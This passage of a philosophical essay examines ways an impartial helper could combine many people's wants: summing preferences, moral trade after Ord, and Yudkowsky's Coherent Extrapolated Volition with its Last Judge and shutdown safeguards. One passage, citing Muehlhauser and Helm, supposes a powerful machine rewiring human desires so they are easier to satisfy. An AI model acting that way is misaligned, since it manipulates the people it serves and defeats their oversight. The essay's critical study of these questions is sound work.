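Beings who don't exist yet are more puzzling. Suppose Ines could use 10 kilograms of steel either to build the robot with feelings, which would make 5,000 paperclips in its lifetime, or to make 10,000 paperclips herself. The robot would want there to be paperclips, and wouldn't care who made them or whether it was around to see them. So if she wants to give it what it would want, she should make the paperclips herself instead of building it.

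A hedonist avoids this puzzle, because a robot that never exists has no pleasure. But if Ines counts the wants of one being that will never exist, she has no obvious reason to leave out the rest, and they include beings with every conceivable aim. For any possible being that prefers an orchard to a pitch with strength *d*, there is another that prefers the pitch with strength *d*. The two cancel out. The same is true of every other choice, so a helper who counted all possible beings might have no reason to do one thing rather than another. (There are infinitely many of them, so the sum may not have an answer at all.)

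She could count a being's wants only if it comes to exist. Then building the robot may do good, even though she could have made twice as many paperclips without it, which the robot would have preferred. On this view, she could do even more good by creating billions of tiny beings that want only for two and two to make four. To avoid that, she could treat a frustrated want as bad and a satisfied one as neutral. But then she would prefer an empty world to a nearly perfect world in which one person once got a paper cut.

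Even if Ines counted only conscious beings who already exist, she would still have to count distant beings who want paperclip factories, and their aims could keep changing. A machine in a distant galaxy might produce one conscious mind after another, with aims picked at random. One might want as many triangles as possible, and the next might want everything to be mauve. These minds would never meet Ines or find out what she does. Yet if enough of them wanted everything to be mauve, she would have to stop saving lives and start painting, and her task would change again when later minds wanted something else.

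Anyone who could build such minds could win any dispute by building enough of them to outvote the other side. For example, the orchard's supporters could defeat the football fans by making 21 robots that love apples.

A village trustee can reasonably ignore most of this, since she can understand and sympathise with what her neighbours want. But that sympathy may be why counting everyone's wants seemed so attractive.

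### Adding wants together

Suppose Ines counts only the villagers. To add up their wants, she needs a common scale for how strong they are. Say the 60 football fans each earn £800 a week and would pay £20 for a pitch, while the 40 apple lovers each earn £400 a week and would pay £25 for an orchard.

| Measure of strength | Pitch | Orchard | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 60 | 40 | Pitch |
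| What people would pay | 60 × £20 = £1,200 | 40 × £25 = £1,000 | Pitch |
| Payment as a share of weekly income | 60 × 2.5% = 150% | 40 × 6.25% = 250% | Orchard |

Counting votes doesn't measure how much people care, and measuring how much they would pay favours the rich. The third measure, the share of their income they would give up, corrects for income, but it assumes that people who would give up the same share want something equally badly. A miser might want an orchard very much and still be willing to give up only a small share of his income for it.

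Ines could instead rate outcomes for each villager on a scale from 0, for the worst that person can imagine, to 1, for the best. Then nobody would gain influence by being excitable. But if a man cares about nothing except apples, his whole scale would depend on the field, while for a woman with children, friends and a job, only a thousandth of hers might. He would count for as much as a thousand people like her, and having only one interest doesn't seem like a good reason to give him so much influence.

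People also want each other to get what they want, which can make it impossible to add up their wants. Suppose Anna and Ben each get 1 from their own concerns, plus some fraction *k* of the other's total. By symmetry, they have the same total, *x*. Then *x* = 1 + *kx*, so *x* = 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, each has a total of 2, and if *k* is 0.9, each has 10. If *k* is 1, the equation has no solution. If *k* is 1.1, each has −10, which would mean, implausibly, that caring so much about each other had made their lives bad. Ines could avoid this problem by ignoring what Anna and Ben want for each other, but that may be what they care about most.

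Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, raise a different worry. If an immensely powerful machine had the goal of satisfying as many human desires as possible, they think changing the desires would probably be easier. Some people's desires can be satisfied only by frustrating other people's, so the machine might rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Similarly, Ines could satisfy the whole village by slipping the apple lovers a pill that made them love football. She can rule this out by counting only the wants people have before she acts, but that rule, though sensible, doesn't follow from the aim of satisfying as many wants as possible.

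### Making a deal

If Ines gets the villagers to agree on a deal, she doesn't need a common scale for comparing their wants. Two children can swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's, and nobody has to work out which of them is more pleased. Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that people with different moral views can gain from trading in the same way.

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. He eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she starts giving 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and that either can end the deal at any time. The table gives invented scores for how each of them rates the changes by their own standards.

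| Change | Victoria's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|
| Paul gives up meat | +10 | −2 |
| Victoria gives more to fight poverty | −3 | +6 |
| Whole deal | +7 | +4 |

Neither would have made the change alone, because each change leaves the person who makes it worse off, but with both changes they are both better off. This would still be true if we multiplied all of Victoria's scores by a thousand, so it doesn't matter whether her 7 is really larger than his 4.

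People on opposite sides of an issue can still trade. Ord imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the two original donations as a net gain of $500 for their own side, and should prefer the deal if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans and Democrats in this way, but it closed before anyone could make a trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

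The football fans could take the field and pay for apple trees along the lanes. If no single plan suited both sides, they could toss a coin. Ord describes two people with different projects and one free afternoon. Suppose each scores working alone at 5, working together on their own project at 10, and working together on the other person's at 4. Neither will simply join the other's project, since each would rather work alone, but both will accept a coin toss, which is worth 7 to each of them, the average of 10 and 4.

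Such deals require a lot of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Ord thinks the second kind of trust is especially hard to secure, because even Paul may not know what he would have done. Someone might also start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. And a deal that suits both parties can make things worse by the standards of people outside it. Ord accepts this, but thinks such losses are unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views trade with each other.

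For an impartial helper, the main difficulty is that a trade needs a starting point. Victoria already controls her income and Paul his diet, so it is clear what each would be giving up. But neither the apple lovers nor the football fans control the field, because Ines does. If she would lay out a pitch without a deal, the apple lovers have to offer the football fans something to change it, and if she would plant trees, the football fans have to make the offer. By choosing what happens if the talks fail, she makes much of the decision she had hoped to leave to them.

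Trade also does little for those who have nothing to offer. The animals in Victoria and Paul's deal benefit only because Victoria cares about them.

### Acting only where people agree

The third method comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an AI far more powerful than its makers. His answer can also serve as a theory of how to help many people at once.

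Yudkowsky calls a person's idealised preference their *volition*. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. For humanity as a whole, he proposes working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The machine should then act where their wants *cohere*, meaning roughly that many people would strongly agree and few would strongly object.

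Yudkowsky's proposal takes into account how strong and clear a want is, as well as how many people share it. A strong, clear want in 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused one in 60 per cent. A person's want carries less weight if it contradicts itself, if nobody can predict what they would end up wanting, or the harder it would be to explain to them as they are now. The proposal also makes it easier to block an action than to approve one. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our much wiser future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. He thinks that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

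Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete when he published it. He had begun to worry that these rules would make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct, since people would have to compromise even about whether to keep compromising. He meant the procedure only as a first step, which people could use to choose a better one.

If people's wants don't cohere, Yudkowsky says the machine shouldn't guess. It should leave options open where people haven't made up their minds, and call a programmer or shut down safely if the whole result is too chaotic. The programmers may then try another reasonable definition of what people want, but they may not keep trying until they get an answer they like. Yudkowsky suggests about three attempts and accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants.

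Ines could apply a similar rule to the field. Nearly everyone would object to a rubbish tip, so she would turn away the waste company. The villagers disagree about the pitch and the orchard, so she would do neither, and the field would fill with nettles. But every villager would prefer either one to nettles, so requiring agreement on a particular plan is too strict. She could instead look for a method of choosing that they would all accept, such as a coin toss. This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he let people replace the procedure.

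Yudkowsky also gives an argument for including everyone. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a machine and sincerely don't want to ruin the future. It would be useless to advise them to adopt his values, so he would advise them not to trust their present opinions and to take account of what all of humanity would want on reflection. Since he would like them to follow that advice, he thinks he should follow it himself. This is a version of the golden rule for people who disagree about almost everything. The argument works only with people who fear they may be wrong.

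"Everyone" here means the human beings alive today. They would decide on reflection whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees' prospects depend on how much people would care about them. Starting with living humans is simpler than including every being with a preference, but the programmers still choose whose wants count at the start.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that people treat their friends like this. He thinks people are unreliable judges of what others would want, and too ready to run others' lives for those others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer. A human helper who followed this advice would come close to the view that she should go by what people endorse now.

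### What could go wrong with agreement

Yudkowsky can't rule out that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to be kind after reflection. The rest wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might agree to let anyone with a powerful enough computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them. This wouldn't harm the majority, and only the kind minority would mind. The majority might also vote to exclude the minority from later decisions.

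He considers writing a list of rights into the machine to prevent this, but rejects the idea. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that fixing the result in advance would make the exercise a farce. Instead, he suggests that a *Last Judge* might look at the outcome before anything happens and say only yes or no, and he would let the programmers switch the machine off but not steer it.

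This limits how much the judge can impose her own will, but she still has to rely on her own values. She may also refuse for a bad reason, like the slave owner who rejects his abolitionist self. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us, so a judge who refused whenever she was horrified would block moral progress as well as disasters.

He also says he would decline to help people do some things, even if they all wanted them on reflection. So although he proposed acting on what humanity coherently wants, he doesn't promise to serve it whatever it turns out to be.

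### Whether people would agree

This method achieves little if people would still disagree after reflection, which LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to hope that people would *converge*. Many disagree only because some of them have their facts wrong or haven't thought hard enough. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out while kindness adds up. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. This is an attractive thought, but kind people can disagree too, since someone like Vera can wish everyone well and still want them all dead.

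Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) are more pessimistic in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. Ines needs less than that, because the villagers only have to agree, not be right. But several of Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts apply to agreement of any kind.

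People with different values largely agree today that health and wealth are good, but the Forethought essay attributes this to their being useful for almost any aim. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure malaria. If people ever had everything they needed, the first might favour a life of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the second would want something quite different. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when, after heavy pressure from the American government, its president said he had received a revelation that the practice should stop.

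The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot can't be far apart after 10 metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, the gap grows from less than 2 metres to about 17 miles. People have done so little moral reflection that how close their views are now is weak evidence of where they would end up.

A realist could object that if there is a truth about value and reflection tends to lead towards it, people who start with different values might still end up agreeing. Many societies have abandoned slavery and come to value democracy, which may seem to support her view. But we judge that history by modern values, so we should expect it to look like progress towards them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that the causes of past progress will be enough in future. Chickens, of which people slaughter about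 200 million a day, can't protest or strike as oppressed people could.

One could also hope that everyone shares the same basic standards of reasoning, and that these lead to the same values, as Korsgaard thinks. The standards would then have to be definite enough to settle what to value, and Caligula's defenders deny that they are. Better information would settle some disputes, such as an argument about euthanasia between people who disagree only about its effects on society, but not the dispute over the field, because the villagers already agree on the facts.

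Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach a very good future is for some people to converge on a view of value and then bargain with the rest. Bargaining works best when each side wants things the other would hardly miss, and works badly when both want to use the same scarce resource, such as a field or all the stars in a galaxy, in different ways.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse answered readers' questions about the essay and others in the same series, he agreed that some people have less reason to worry. For example, someone who wants only her own corner of the world to be as she likes it, and the rest to be free of anything repugnant, may get all that through trade, even if other people hardly share her values. One reader asked why anyone should aim at the best possible future if the essay is right that people will probably miss it. The reader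 compared society to a ship, and thought it wiser to improve the ship so that it reliably reached better waters than to steer for one tiny island.

His suggestion also works for a helper. The villagers may never agree on the best use of a field, but they would all like her to clear the nettles.

### A minority that wants everyone dead

Suppose 5 of the 100 villagers would, on reflection, want everyone dead. An asteroid is heading for the village, and only Ines can deflect it.

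If she adds up their wants and treats them as equally strong, the 95 who want to save the village easily outweigh the 5 who don't. But the five still count, as the desert sadists did, and they would win by 100 to 95 if their wants were 20 times as strong as everyone else's.

If she tries to broker a deal, she can serve someone like Vera quite well. Vera is unlikely to get the other villagers to die, so she may gladly drop the idea in return for a hospice and better conditions on the local farms. Caligula is harder to satisfy because he most wants other people to suffer.

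If the five have a bomb, they can demand almost anything in return for not using it, and the others may be better off agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such threats could cancel out the gains from trade. Ines could exclude the threat from the starting point for the bargain, on the grounds that nobody is entitled to blow up a village, but she would then be relying on a view about rights as well as on what each side would accept.

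If she acts only when everyone agrees, any one of the five can stop her from deflecting the asteroid. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because it weighs objections instead of giving each person a veto. Five objections wouldn't outweigh 95 strong and clear wishes to live, and his rules make it easier to prevent something than to bring it about.

None of the three methods would save the village if the other 95 would share Vera's view on reflection. The wants would all be on one side, there would be nothing to trade, and everyone would agree. A Last Judge could stop a machine from killing people by switching it off, but that wouldn't deflect an asteroid. Ines's reason for deflecting it would have to be that the villagers now want to live, whatever they would want on reflection, or that she thinks their lives are worth saving.
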